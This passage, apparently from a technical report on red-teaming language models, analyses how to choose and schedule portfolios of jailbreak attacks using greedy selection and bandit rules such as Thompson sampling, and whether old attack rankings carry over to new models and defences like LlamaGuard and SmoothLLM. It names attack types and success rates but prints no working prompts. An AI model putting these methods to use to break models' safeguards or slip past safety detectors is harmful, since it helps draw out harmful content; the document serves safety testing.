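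Using eight solvers instead of one produced most of the improvement, even when the groups were random. PCIT was still clearly better than the other methods in three of the four tests and level with ParHydra in the fourth. The comparison slightly favours ParHydra and the similar-problem method, because their rows show the best of several variants.

Grouping problems by their measurable features was hardly better than grouping them at random. Lindauer and colleagues also found that grouping by features did consistently worse than ParHydra, partly because problems that had different features didn't always need different solvers. The same could well be true of jailbreaks, where training one attack on requests about weapons and another on requests about fraud may produce two attacks with the same weaknesses. Grouping requests by which attacks succeed on them would make more sense.

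### When the attacks are random

Recording each result as yes or no assumes that repeating the attack would give the same result. AutoAE ensures this by fixing every attack's random choices. Jailbreak testers can rarely do so, because a target on a company's servers may respond differently to the same prompt.

As in the previous section, the remedy is to record several runs and replace each yes or no with an estimated chance of success. If runs are independent, adding an attack raises the portfolio's chance of success on each request by the attack's own chance of success multiplied by the chance that all the current members fail. The chance that they all fail can only shrink as the portfolio grows, so returns still diminish, and the greedy guarantee applies to expected coverage too.

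The tester should also let greedy selection pick the same attack more than once, counting each run as a separate member, so that each pick can either repeat an attack or add a different one. In the previous section's first example, where B was strong on the requests where A was weak, greedy selection would pick A, B, A and B, which is the best way to divide the four attempts.

An attack that failed on all 20 recorded runs against a request may still succeed on a later one. Under the Beta model from the third section, with α = 0.4 and β = 4, the chance is about 1.6% per run. That hardly matters for a budget of five runs, but if the chance stayed constant, 200 runs would give at least one success 96% of the time. Choosing attacks for a large budget therefore requires more recorded runs per request, or at least a statistical model of the hard requests.

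### Picking winners from a small record

When a tester compares many attacks on few requests, the winner often ranks first partly through luck. Suppose 20 attacks all have a true success rate of 30%. If each runs on the same 50 requests and their results are independent, the top one will score about 42% on average. On new requests, it will average 30%.

Greedy selection makes this worse because later picks depend on fewer and fewer requests. Suppose the first few members leave ten requests unbroken, and 30 other attacks each have a 5% chance of breaking any one of them. The probability that at least one of the 30 breaks two or more of the ten is 93%. That attack will appear to break at least a fifth of the hard requests, at least four times its true rate. Checking every possible set doesn't help, because comparing more sets makes it more likely that one looks good by chance.

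*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* shows that choosing a single attack from a small sample can fail badly. The paper describes an attacker who tries every jailbreak on a few requests and then uses only the most successful one. For one Llama model, it was easy to find an order of the requests in which an encoding attack did best on the first few. That attack succeeded on only 5.1% of the evaluation requests, whereas a method that kept learning from its results reached 67.2% after seeing the requests in the same order. The order was chosen to be misleading, so this is closer to a worst case than a typical result.

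Settings tuned on past problems can do worse than the defaults on new ones. The first settings that ParHydra found for the solver Lingeling, using 100 training problems, failed on 82 of the 300 test problems, while the default settings failed on 72. The members ParHydra added later made up for this.

The best protection is to test on more requests, even if that means fewer runs on each. A tester can also limit the number of candidates by dropping near-copies of the same attack before looking at the results.

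More requests won't help, though, if they differ from the ones the tester will face. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2017) note in *A Coevolutionary Approach to Experience-based Optimization* that tuning methods generally assume the training problems represent future ones, and that researchers have disputed this assumption for standard test sets. A portfolio chosen on short, blunt requests may be wrong for a tester worried about long technical ones.

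### How many members to include

If every member has its own budget, a larger portfolio never looks worse on the record used to choose it. AutoAE stops adding attacks only when none would increase success or the budget runs out, so it would include an attack that broke just one extra request by luck.

A tester can find a better point to stop adding members by holding out some of the requests, running greedy selection on the rest, and measuring the portfolio on the held-out requests after each member is added. Lindauer and colleagues did this for ParHydra. The table shows how many of the 300 test problems were unfinished after each addition.

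| Solvers in the portfolio | Lingeling | clasp |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 136 |
| 2 | 65 | 118 |
| 3 | 60 | 115 |
| 4 | 56 | 115 |
| 5 | 58 | 105 |
| 6 | 60 | 103 |
| 7 | 59 | 102 |
| 8 | 55 | 96 |

The second solver helped the most in both cases. For Lingeling, the third and fourth also helped, but the last four together reduced the number of failures by only one. The clasp portfolio was still improving at eight solvers, so a fixed size of four would have suited Lingeling but not clasp.

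Part of Lingeling's stall came from the competition for memory described in the second section. When Lindauer and colleagues ran eight identical copies of one solver with the same random choices, failures rose from 82 to 92. Attacks on a remote model mostly avoid competing for memory, but each new member leaves fewer attempts for the others, so held-out coverage can fall as the portfolio grows.

The tester should therefore keep the total budget the same at every portfolio size. If two sizes do about equally well, the smaller is the safer choice. With 100 held-out requests, a gain of one percentage point is a single request, which could easily be luck.

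The held-out requests used to choose the portfolio's size can't also give a fair estimate of its success rate, because the winning size may have done well on them by luck. The final success rate should come from a third set of requests that wasn't used for any choice. When requests are scarce, the tester can rotate the sets so that each request is used in each role. Rewordings of the same request should stay in the same set, or the test will be too easy.

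### Greedy selection in jailbreak research

No published jailbreak study seems to use greedy selection to choose attack methods by how many requests they cover together, though several come close. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) uses greedy methods to build a test set, but it selects individual prompts rather than attack methods. One of its methods takes the prompts that worked on the most models, which doesn't guarantee that every harmful goal is covered, and another takes the best prompts for each goal. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues used greedy selection to pick 50 requests to represent a list of 278, and their selection scored 11% higher than random choice on a measure of representativeness. Selecting requests this way could reduce the work of building a record, but it doesn't help to choose the attacks.

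In the closest study, *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) chose greedily from ten categories of attack to find those most useful for defence. They gave a model examples of the chosen attacks with safe responses, and measured how well it resisted jailbreaks without refusing harmless requests. On a scale from 0 to 1, the undefended model scored 0.20. The next table gives the defended model's scores.

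| How the attacks were chosen | Two attacks | Four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Highest success rates | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| At random (average of five sets) | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Greedy selection | 0.85 | 0.94 |

With two attacks, choosing by success rate was slightly worse than choosing at random. With four, it did much better, because it picked three of the four attacks that greedy selection picked. In a test on another model, success rates were only weakly related to how useful each attack was by itself. Role-play attacks never succeeded on the undefended model, but they were the second most useful for defending it.

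These results support choosing attacks as a set, but greedy selection had an advantage in the comparison. It picked its attacks using the same scores reported in the table, which took 19 evaluations for the two-attack set, while ranking by success rate used none of those scores. The 63% guarantee doesn't obviously apply, since it requires that adding an attack never lowers the score, and here random sets of four scored lower than random sets of two.

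Zhou and colleagues also ran simulations in which they could calculate the best possible set. They created 90 artificial problems with 20 attacks each, some redundant and some complementary, and measured how much of the possible improvement over random choice each method achieved. For sets of three, greedy selection achieved 85%, while ranking attacks by individual value achieved 53%. For sets of nine, they achieved 83% and 32%. Ranking fell further behind as the sets grew because it kept adding attacks that duplicated earlier ones. Measuring how often real jailbreaks duplicate one another in this way requires a full attack record.

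## Should the mix be fixed beforehand or change as results come in?

Greedy selection fixes the portfolio before the test begins. If its strongest attack fails on the first thirty requests, the tester still runs it on the thirty-first. The tester can instead shift attempts towards the attacks that are working. This usually gets more requests past the target for the same number of attempts, but the score then depends partly on how quickly the tester learned which attacks work, so it is harder to compare across targets.

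### Bandits and regret

Statisticians call this the multi-armed bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines that pay out at different, unknown rates, and can learn a machine's rate only by playing it. For a red team, each attack is a machine, each request is a play and a jailbreak is a payout, so the tester learns only about the attack it ran.

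A good rule for changing the mix has to keep trying attacks that look inferior some of the time. Suppose attack A breaks 60% of requests and attack B breaks 30%, and the tester tries each once, then always uses the one with the highest success rate so far. There is a 12% chance (0.4 × 0.3) that A fails its first try and B succeeds. The tester then uses B for the rest of the test, because B's success rate can never fall to A's rate of zero.

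Regret measures how much a rule loses by not knowing the answer in advance:

regret = success rate of the best single attack over all requests − success rate of the rule.

If A would have broken 600 of 1,000 requests and the tester broke 540, the regret is 6 percentage points. With a good rule, regret shrinks towards zero as the number of requests grows.

One such rule, EXP3, gives every attack a weight and picks attacks at random, mostly in proportion to their weights. When an attack succeeds, EXP3 raises its weight, and does so by more if the attack was unlikely to be picked, to make up for how rarely it is tried. With n attacks and T requests, the regret is at most a constant times √(n ln n / T). For 70 attacks and 9,036 requests, the square root is 0.18. Running all 70 attacks on every request would reduce it to √(ln n / T), or 0.02, but would take 70 times as many queries.

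### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, uses a Beta distribution for each attack to represent what the tester believes about its success rate. The third section used the same family of curves for the difficulty of requests. Here the first parameter counts the attack's successes and the second counts its failures.

The tester can use past tests to set a starting estimate of an attack's success rate. Suppose an attack succeeded 80% of the time in earlier tests, and the tester gives that record the weight of five trials, as *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* does. The record then counts as four successes and one failure. Adding one to each count, so that neither starts at zero, gives Beta(5, 2), which has a mean of 5/7, or 71%. If the attack then fails on three requests in a row, the distribution becomes Beta(5, 5) and its mean drops to 50%.

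Before each request, the tester draws one random value from every attack's distribution and runs the attack with the highest value. An attack with a short record has a wide distribution, so its value is sometimes high enough for the tester to run it. A new attack with no record starts at Beta(1, 1), under which every success rate is equally likely. Its value would be higher than that of the attack at Beta(5, 2) 29% of the time, and half the time after that attack's three failures.

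The weight on past tests determines how quickly new results change the estimate. If the same 80% record counted as 50 trials, the prior would be Beta(41, 11), and three failures would lower its mean only from 79% to 75%. A heavy weight makes sense if the target resembles the ones in the record.

### Seventy jailbreaks on fifteen models

Shukla and colleagues tested these rules in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, published in June 2026. They asked whether a non-expert could pick a good jailbreak from the many in circulation. They targeted 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 270 million to 120 billion parameters. The 70 jailbreaks were fixed ways of rewriting a request, such as role-play, encodings and instructions about the form of the answer.

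In the experiment's first stage, a rule chose one jailbreak to try on each of 9,036 harmful requests and was updated after every result. In the second stage, the rule stayed fixed and chose one jailbreak for each of 1,239 new requests. Trying all 70 jailbreaks on every first-stage request would have taken about 630,000 queries per model.

On the new requests, Thompson sampling did 37 points better than uniform random choice on average, and EXP3 did 27 points better. The next table comes from a variant in which the rules learned on five fields of misuse, such as finance or healthcare, and were then tested on requests from a sixth. Averages in the main experiment were within about 6 points of those in the table.

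| Rule | Takes the request's text into account | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sees all 70 results for every request | no | 86% |
| Thompson sampling | no | 85% |
| EXP3 | no | 73% |
| LinUCB | yes | 70% |
| SquareCB | yes | 54% |
| LinearCB | yes | 47% |

Thompson sampling came within two points of a rule that used 70 times as much information. EXP3 did worse, even though its guarantee holds for any sequence of results, while the one for Thompson sampling assumes that each attack has a fixed success rate.

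The three rules that take the request into account all did worse than the simpler rules, although they could in principle have done best because they can choose different attacks for different requests. Shukla and colleagues say they don't know exactly why.

They also report that the bandit rules outperformed the best jailbreaks, meaning those with the highest averages across all 15 models, not the best one for each model. A rule that has stopped learning and ignores the request's text can't be expected to beat the best jailbreak for a given model, because its success rate is a weighted average of the success rates of the jailbreaks it uses. The rules did find that jailbreak in few attempts, which matters most when it is an unusual one. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the jailbreak with the highest average across models succeeded on only 6% of requests, while Thompson sampling reached 49%.

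How much you can gain by changing the mix as results come in depends on how unequal the attacks are. *RedTWIZ* (2025), which describes an attack system built for a red-teaming competition, compared strict rotation through seven attacks with three bandit rules. Each got 200 tries after 200 exploratory ones.

| Rule | Llama 3.1 8B | Amazon Nova Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rotation | 78% | 80% | 29% |
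| Best attack so far, with 30% random choices | 85% | 85% | 57% |
| Upper confidence bound | 84% | 87.5% | 65.5% |
| Thompson sampling | 84% | 87% | 70.5% |

The upper confidence bound rule adds a bonus to each attack's observed success rate, and the bonus is larger for attacks that have been tried less. Most attacks worked on the two weaker targets, so rotation lost little there. On Claude, Thompson sampling more than doubled the success rate. The exploratory tries lower the overall success rate, though. If they succeeded 29% of the time on Claude, the average over all 400 tries was about 50%.

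### The best attack and the best set

All these rules are designed to match the single best attack, so a tester can have zero regret and still miss requests on which another attack in the library would have succeeded.

In the first section's table, attacks A and B together cover no more requests than A alone, while A and C cover 80%. A bandit rule that can run two attacks per request would settle on A and B, which have the highest success rates, and would try C less often as it learned. Learning during the test therefore does not correct the mistake of choosing attacks by their historical ranking.

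The results with several passes come closest to testing a set of attacks. Shukla and colleagues let their rules pick up to five different jailbreaks for each new request. Compared with a single pass, two passes raised the success rate by as much as 19 points and five by as much as 36. With five passes, the highest average success rate across the 15 models was 97%. Many of the requests were easy, since 44% succeeded without a jailbreak.

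The models were set to always give the same response to the same prompt, so repeating a jailbreak would have gained nothing. The extra successes therefore came from switching jailbreaks. Some of these successes only made up for a poor first pick, especially with rules like EXP3 that choose at random. The rest are evidence that the jailbreaks complement each other. But the study didn't include a comparison with five jailbreaks chosen greedily from the same data, so we can't tell how much coverage was lost by ranking jailbreaks on individual success.

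A bandit can learn a complementary set if the tester changes what counts as a payout. One way is to keep a separate learner for each place in the running order, and to credit the second learner only with requests that the first attack failed to break. With the attacks from the first section's table, C would then score 50% in second place and B would score zero. Streeter and Golovin worked out an online version of greedy selection in 2008. *Trading Off Resource Budgets for Improved Regret Bounds* (2022) gives its guarantee: if OPT is the average coverage of the best fixed sequence of B attacks, chosen in hindsight from N, then

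(1 − 1/e) × OPT − average coverage achieved ≤ constant × √(B ln N / T).

With enough requests, the learner reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage, just as greedy selection does on a finished record. But this bound assumes that the tester finds out afterwards how every sequence would have done on each request. A red team sees only the results of the attacks it ran, so it would need more requests to learn as much.

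Stopping at the first success has a similar effect by accident. If A usually runs first, B runs only on requests that A failed to break. B fails on all of them, so it drops in the ranking while C rises.

### Attackers with a memory

A language model, rather than a formula, can choose the attacks. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one AI agent reads new research papers and turns them into working attacks, while another decides which attacks to use. The second agent has a memory of earlier requests and the attacks used on them, each attack's success rate and cost, and the steps already taken on the current request. For each new request, it looks up similar earlier ones and picks an attack. It can then apply another attack to the result, so it builds chains, as defined in the first section, rather than portfolios.

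To find out what the memory contributed, they tested the system on GPT-4o with 240 HarmBench requests and changed only how it chose attacks.

| How the system chose | Success rate | Queries per request |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with memory | 69% | 16 |
| Language model without memory | 43% | 24 |
| At random | 12% | 20 |

The memory added 26 points and cut queries by a third, even though it started empty and the agent spent roughly the first tenth of the requests exploring. The language model's own judgement added slightly more, 31 points over random choice.

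It's less clear that the system needed to keep choosing. On another target, Llama-3.1-70B, it reached 82%. The team also ran each of the ten best combinations from the system's memory alone on the whole test set, and the top one reached 83%. That figure is a little high because the best of the ten was picked using the same test requests, but on that target the memory seems to have been useful mainly for finding one strong combination.

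Removing the memory removes both the stored attacks and the information about which ones work. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking*, measured the two effects separately using 150 requests to the model Qwen3.5. Their attacker, MemoAttack, succeeded on 72.0% of requests with no memory, 78.7% when it picked from its memory at random, and 93.3% when it picked by a form of Thompson sampling that also used the state of the current attack. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing well among the stored attacks.

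### A stronger baseline for portfolios

Learning can also take place within a single request. In *Red-TTT*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) used language models to write jailbreak prompts and, between rounds of an attack, retrained them on scores for the target's responses. Across 12 combinations of attacker and target, average success was 72.4% with retraining and 55.9% when the same models were sampled repeatedly without it, with 120 samples per request in both cases.

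Portfolios therefore have to beat a stronger control. The fourth section's control was the best single attack, run repeatedly on the portfolio's whole budget. If that attack can learn, it should be allowed to do so in the control. A portfolio that broke 65% of these requests would be 9 points better than repeated sampling but 7 points worse than a single attacker that learned.

Splitting the budget also hurts an attack that learns from its attempts more than one whose attempts are independent, because the learning attack has fewer attempts to learn from. It can still be part of a portfolio, but it may need most of the budget. The comparison measures the budget in samples and excludes the computing needed for retraining, so the gap could be smaller if measured in dollars.

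### What learning does to the score

When a rule learns from one request to the next, the order of the requests can change its success rate. Suppose attack A breaks only requests 1 to 50 and attack B breaks only requests 51 to 100. The tester starts with A, tries one attack per request, and switches whenever an attack fails. In numerical order, A succeeds 50 times and fails on request 51, then B breaks the remaining 49, for a success rate of 99%. If the same requests come in the order 51, 1, 52, 2 and so on, every attempt fails.

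Thompson sampling is much less fragile than this rule, but it has a milder form of the same dependence, as does the number of attempts a test takes. Over a sequence of 400 requests, MemoAttack needed an average of 19.7 attempts per request for the first 50 and 10.9 for the last 50. Zhang and colleagues ran the sequence in only one order, so some of the fall could be due to easier requests near the end. Either way, a target tested with 50 requests would seem harder to break than the same target tested with 400. Averaging the results over several random orders corrects for the luck of the order but not for the length of the test. Red-TTT avoids both problems by resetting its attacker before every request, but the attacker then has to relearn each time.

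Comparing targets is even harder when the attacker learns. If it breaks 60% of requests on one model and 40% on another, the second model may be safer, or the attacker may have started slowly on it. The two models will also have faced different attacks. A fixed portfolio runs the same attacks on every target, but the comparison can still be unfair. A portfolio built around the jailbreaks that did best across the 15 models in the *Average Jane* study could have made gpt-oss-20b look far safer than it was. A fixed portfolio is better for checking whether a new version of a model has improved on the last one, but learning is better for finding out how badly a model can fail, because real attackers also drop what doesn't work.

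Changing the mix as results come in also leaves a poorer record for the next test. In the Llama runs of *RedTWIZ*, Thompson sampling gave 121 of its 200 tries to one attack, two to another and none to two more. One of the two untried attacks had succeeded in 89% of its tries under strict rotation. Nobody could tell from those 200 tries how good the rarely tried or untried attacks were. *Red-Bandit* (2025), which uses a bandit to choose between styles of attack, proposes inferring a model's weaknesses from the styles the bandit chooses, but a rarely chosen style may have failed early on by chance.

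Testers can repair part of this by recording the probability that the rule would choose each attack on each request. Suppose an attack had a 5% chance of being chosen on each of 1,000 requests and succeeded 20 times. Dividing 20 by 0.05 gives an estimated 400 successes, or 40%, if it had run on every request. The estimate is right on average but rough, because the attack ran only about 50 times.

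A bandit that tries one attack per request never produces results for two attacks on the same request, so no such correction can recover the overlap between attacks that greedy selection depends on.

A practical compromise is to learn on one set of requests, freeze the result and measure it on another. Freezing reduces performance only slightly. In the *Average Jane* study, two of the rules that read the request gained only 5 and 6 points on average when they kept learning during the final stage. The bandit rules lost much more when they skipped the first stage and learned only on the final requests. The tester can also run every attack on some of the learning requests to see which attacks complement one another. With 30 attacks and 100 requests, that takes 3,000 runs, after which a bandit can use the rest of the learning budget on the attacks that still look useful.

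## Does a portfolio chosen on old tests work against new models and defences?

A portfolio chosen from old records often keeps working on new requests and sometimes on new models. Its performance against new defences is harder to predict, because defences stop some attacks much more often than others. In the most direct experiment on language models, trying attacks in order of past success worked on 77% of requests within five attempts, but on only 19% after the testers added a detector.

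### What can change between tests

The mildest change from the old tests is a new list of requests for the same target. A developer may replace the model with a successor, or the tester may switch to another developer's model, which probably has different weaknesses. The developer may also add a defence, such as a classifier that screens inputs and outputs, without changing the model.

A lower success rate doesn't by itself make an old ranking useless. If a defence halved every attack's success rate, the best attack would still be the best. But few defences are so even-handed. With a detector in place, an attack has to get a harmful answer from the model and also get past the detector, so

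P(success) = P(model complies) × P(detector lets it through, if the model complies).

Suppose attack A gets a harmful answer on 60% of requests and attack B on 20%. If a detector lets through 10% of A's successes and 80% of B's, their success rates fall to 6% and 16%, which makes B the better attack.

A portfolio can also become outdated even if the ranking of individual attacks stays the same. In the first section's table, A breaks requests 1 to 3, B breaks 2 and 3, and C breaks only 4. Suppose a new filter blocks any answer on the subject of request 4. The ranking is still A, B, C, but C now breaks nothing, so the best pair covers 60% of requests instead of 80%.

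### AutoAE on 45 image defences

The best results for an old portfolio come from image classifiers. Liu and colleagues built the two AutoAE portfolios using models that ranked 49th and 14th on their leaderboards, to test whether attacks chosen on weak defences would work on strong ones. They then ran the portfolios, without retuning, on 45 leading defences.

AutoAE did at least as well as the existing portfolios on 44 of the 45 defences. One of those portfolios searched for a new combination of attacks for each defence, but it had results for only 13 of the 45. On 29 defences, AutoAE lowered the model's accuracy further than any earlier attack had.

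In 22 of these 29 records, the gain was less than 0.1 percentage points. The median gain was 0.04 points, or four images in 10,000. Against the top-ranked defence, for example, the model classified 66.58% of images correctly under the hand-picked AutoAttack and 66.53% under AutoAE. The gains were larger on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that AutoAE had not used for training, ranging from 0.2 to 1.4 points.

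So AutoAE lost nothing by using old defences, but it had little advantage to lose, since AutoAttack did almost as well without any training. The transfer was also easy because every attack had a strict limit on how far it could change a picture, and every defence always gave the same answer to the same picture. Many of the defences were probably similar, too, since 17 of the 45 came from papers led by just two researchers. Jailbreaks have no such limit on how far they can change a prompt, and a developer can defend a language model with a separate program that works quite differently from the model.

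Liu and colleagues warn that AutoAE may do badly if the candidate attacks are too alike, or if the training defence is too weak to separate good portfolios from bad ones. They also built a portfolio for the top-ranked defence, which cut that defence's accuracy to 46.3%. If that is right, the old portfolio missed successful attacks on a fifth of all images. But the new portfolio came from the same pool of attacks, and such a large gap is hard to reconcile with the tiny differences elsewhere in the study. Someone should repeat the experiment before testers rely on the result.

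The answer depends on whether the tester reuses the attack methods or the finished attacks. One defence classified 89.7% of unaltered images correctly. Running AutoAE directly against it lowered its accuracy by 30 points, while images that AutoAE had prepared against two other defences lowered it by only 15 and 7 points respectively. A tester should therefore rerun the old methods on the new target where possible.

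### Reusing prompts on new language models

*Jailbreak Distillation* tested finished prompts on language models and got better results. It generated prompts for 200 HarmBench requests and selected among them using four small open models. It then sent the selected prompts to ten other models, some newer, some larger and some from other developers. The table shows average results on those ten.

| How the prompts were selected | Prompts that worked | Requests broken by at least one prompt |
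|---|---|---|
| At random | 53% | 67% |
| Most successful on the four small models | 82% | 67% |
| Best prompts for each request | 73% | 85% |

Past success predicted well which prompts would work on new models. But selecting prompts on past success alone broke no more requests than selecting them at random, because it left 22.5% of the requests without any prompt. Selecting the best prompts for each request instead lowered the success rate per prompt by 9 percentage points but raised union coverage, the share of requests broken by at least one prompt, by 18 points.

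This is encouraging for portfolios because it shows that a set chosen for coverage on old models can keep that advantage on new ones. However, the researchers used the same requests throughout and chose prompts rather than attack methods.

### An old ranking against a new defence

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming*, from October 2026, reports the experiment with the detector. It used the 30 attacks from *Jailbreak Foundry* against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma-4-26B and GPT-5.2. For each request in a public list, JailbreakBench, the testers put the attacks in order and ran them until one succeeded or five had failed. They compared four ways of choosing the order:

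- The historical ranking sorted the attacks by their success rates on 50 requests from an older list.
- Thompson sampling, described in the previous section, started from those rates and updated them during the test.
- A language model, GPT-4o, read the request, the past rates, and descriptions of the attacks and the target, and then chose an order.
- The combined method took the language model's order and adjusted it as results came in.

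The adjustment in the combined method is small. Each attack gets one point for every place it stands above the bottom of the order, plus

log((1 + successes) / (1 + failures)).

An attack that has failed 20 times and never succeeded loses 3.0 points, or about three places.

With no defence, trying attacks in order of their past success rates broke 99% of requests on DeepSeek, 90% on Gemma and 77% on GPT-5.2 within five attempts. Without past rates, the order is random, and it broke 83%, 74% and 19%. Past rates therefore helped most on GPT-5.2, the hardest target. Part of that gap may be luck, because the random-order results are all whole percentages, which suggests that the testers tried only one random order per model.

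Two other methods made up for a missing record on GPT-5.2. Thompson sampling broke 64% of requests when it started with no past rates, and the language model broke 55% using only the descriptions.

The past rates appear to come from the same three models without any defence, since the study treats undefended runs as its historical profile. If so, these results show that a ranking can carry over to new requests, but not whether it carries over to new models. The change of requests was also mild. The study compared the difficulty of the old and new requests using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. It was 0.08 for GPT-5.2 with no defence and 0.63 with the detector.

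The testers then put three defences around GPT-5.2, one at a time. Backtranslation uses the model's response to work out what the user was really asking for. SmoothLLM runs several slightly altered copies of the prompt and combines the results. LlamaGuard, the detector, is a separate model that classifies inputs and outputs as safe or unsafe. The table shows the share of requests for which a jailbreak succeeded within five attempts.

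| Order of attacks | No defence | Backtranslation | SmoothLLM | LlamaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical ranking | 77% | 62% | 51% | 19% |
| Thompson sampling | 77.6% | 62.2% | 54.8% | 25.4% |
| Language model | 79% | 67% | 54% | 28% |
| Combined method | 79.8% | 67% | 55% | 34.6% |

With LlamaGuard, the historical ranking lost 58 points. The combined method recovered 15.6 of them, so at least that much of the loss came from using an outdated order. Much of the remaining 42-point loss probably happened because LlamaGuard stops most attacks, but a better order might have recovered some of it. One could check by running all 30 attacks on every request with LlamaGuard on and working out the best order in hindsight. The study's measure of difficulty already depends on such results, so this may not need new tests.

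The attack that had ranked first fell out of the top ten, and the one that had ranked seventh became the best. A tester who followed the old ranking for five attempts would not have reached it. Their coverage was 19% after three attempts, and the fourth and fifth did not raise it.

A random order with no defence also broke 19% of requests on GPT-5.2. The two figures come from different targets, so we can't tell from them whether the detector made the old ranking no better than chance. Nobody tried a random order with the detector on, and it might have broken far fewer than 19%.

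Having several attacks can protect a tester from an outdated ranking. The backtranslation defence cut the historical ranking's success on the first attempt from 36% to 12%, but success within five attempts fell only from 77% to 62%, because later attacks broke many of the requests on which the top-ranked attack now failed.

The study doesn't test complementary sets, since it scores each attack separately by its past success rate. It does tell the language model to put varied attacks near the top. That may be why the language model did 9 points better than the historical ranking against LlamaGuard, even though its prompt described GPT-5.2 and not the detector. The language model may also have been good at matching attacks to requests. A set of five attacks chosen greedily from the same old results would have been a useful comparison.

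The methods were allowed the same number of attempts but used different amounts of computing. Against LlamaGuard, the combined method used about 22,500 tokens per request, including those for choosing the order, while the historical ranking used 13,300. About 90% of the input for choosing the order came from a cache, and cached input is usually cheaper.

### New versions and other developers' models

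Evidence on successor models is more scattered. *PIG* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested the same attacks on two generations of Meta's Llama models. The models are now old, and the attacks were meant to extract private data, such as a bank account number, rather than harmful instructions. But the results show how much the ranking of attacks can change between generations. The next table gives success rates for five of the attacks. In the third column, Llama 3 had an extra instruction to follow privacy policies.

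| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, extra instruction | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual formats and encodings | 85% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Request hidden in code | 29% | 81% | 1% | 97% |
| Request rewritten and nested in another task | 20% | 46% | 3% | 46% |
| Examples of compliance in the prompt | 7% | 99% | 28% | 6% |
| Prompt refined by a second model | 0% | 80% | 6% | 3% |

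The best attack on Llama 2 was also the best on Llama 3, so choosing a single attack from the old results would have worked. The rest of the ranking changed much more. Across 11 attacks, the rank correlation between the two generations was about 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Only two of the four best attacks on Llama 2 were among the four best on Llama 3. A tester choosing from the Llama 2 results would have dropped the attack that uses a second model to refine prompts, but that attack succeeded 80% of the time on Llama 3.

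The attacks ranked differently again when the model came from another developer. Placing examples of compliance in the prompt worked almost every time on Llama 3 and hardly ever on GPT-4o. The extra instruction also affected attacks unevenly. It stopped nearly all attempts that hid requests in code but lowered the best attack's success rate by only 17 points.

Newer models show signs of the same thing. In Franco's tests of Claude, tree search succeeded about equally often on Opus 4.8 and the later Fable 5.1, but a single persuasive rewording succeeded more than twice as often on Fable 5.1.

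An old attack sometimes still works on a later model. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) took a jailbreak posted on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 and tried it on the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It succeeded on every harmful request they sent, although the model refused all of them when asked directly. The old jailbreak took about 15 minutes of effort, while two other attacks took 45 and 150 minutes and succeeded 99.6% of the time. In a case like this, a tester needs only one attack, and a record of old ones is the best place to find it.

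But models differ in how well they resist known attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models varied more than a hundredfold. Whether an old attack still works depends partly on whether the developer knows about it. As described in the first section, Anthropic added a classifier aimed at one jailbreak before bringing Fable 5 back. If testers report their most successful attacks and developers block those first, the attacks that ranked highest in old tests will lose their effectiveness before the others.

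Struppek and colleagues point out that a developer can't patch an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Old test results for that exact version therefore stay accurate, as long as nobody puts a new defence around the model.

A set of attacks tuned on a few models can work poorly on others. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* chose settings for each attack using three models and about 15 practice requests, then tested the attacks on eight open models. On average, the attacks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.1% to 18.7%, but on three of the larger models they produced fewer unsafe responses than the plain requests did.

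The designers suggest that the models may be robust, may have failed to understand the disguised requests, or may have refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. Errors in judging could also be responsible. These figures are averages over attacks, so the attacks together could still have succeeded on more requests than the plain versions did.

### Holding out model families and later dates

A tester can check beforehand how well a selection method works on new models and defences. Holding out some requests, as the section on choosing from records recommends, only shows how well a portfolio will do on new requests. To prepare for a model from a new developer, the tester should leave out all of one developer's models, choose the portfolio using the rest, and measure it on the models left out. The tester can then repeat this for each developer. To prepare for a successor to an existing model,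 the tester should choose the portfolio using models released before some date and measure it on later ones. For new defences, the tester should likewise leave out some defences when choosing the portfolio and measure it against those.

Splitting the models at random would make the test too easy, because each test model would usually have a close relative among the models used to choose the portfolio. Averages can also mislead. Suppose attack P breaks 90% of requests on four old models and none on the newest, while attack Q breaks 50% on all five. P has the higher average, 72% against 50%, so a tester with room for one attack would choose it. Measuring on the newest model alone would show that P no longer works.

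The weakness of this approach is that most records cover few developers. If a portfolio and the best single attack were equally good, the portfolio would still win on all three of the held-out model families one time in eight by luck. Adding thousands of requests doesn't help, because the records would still cover too few independent models.

Attacks that use another model to write or refine their prompts add a complication, because that model should not be among the targets either. MLCommons has this rule but broke it once by accident, when a version of the small model Qwen2.5-7B helped to write one attack's prompts and was also a target. The effect is easy to bound. Let R be the model's average rate of unsafe responses over 11 attacks, and x its rate for the suspect attack. Leaving that attack out lowers the average by

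R − (11R − x)/10 = (x − R)/10,

which is at most (1 − R)/10. If R were 30%, the correction could be no more than 7 points. The designers plan to check for this automatically in the next version, by comparing the underlying model files rather than the names under which companies offer them.

### Keeping some of the budget for exploration

No held-out test can cover a defence that nobody has built yet, so a tester should also use part of the budget to try attacks outside the chosen set. For example, if the plan is to run five attacks on each of 600 requests, the first 300 of those 3,000 attempts would be enough to try 30 attacks once on each of ten requests.

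An attack that breaks 20% of requests on the new target has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten requests, even if it ranked low in the old tests. If an attack with a past success rate of 60% fails on all ten, it has almost certainly become less effective, because at its old rate that would happen only about once in 9,500 such tests. Ten requests are therefore enough to decide which attacks to test further, though too few to measure how much their successes overlap.

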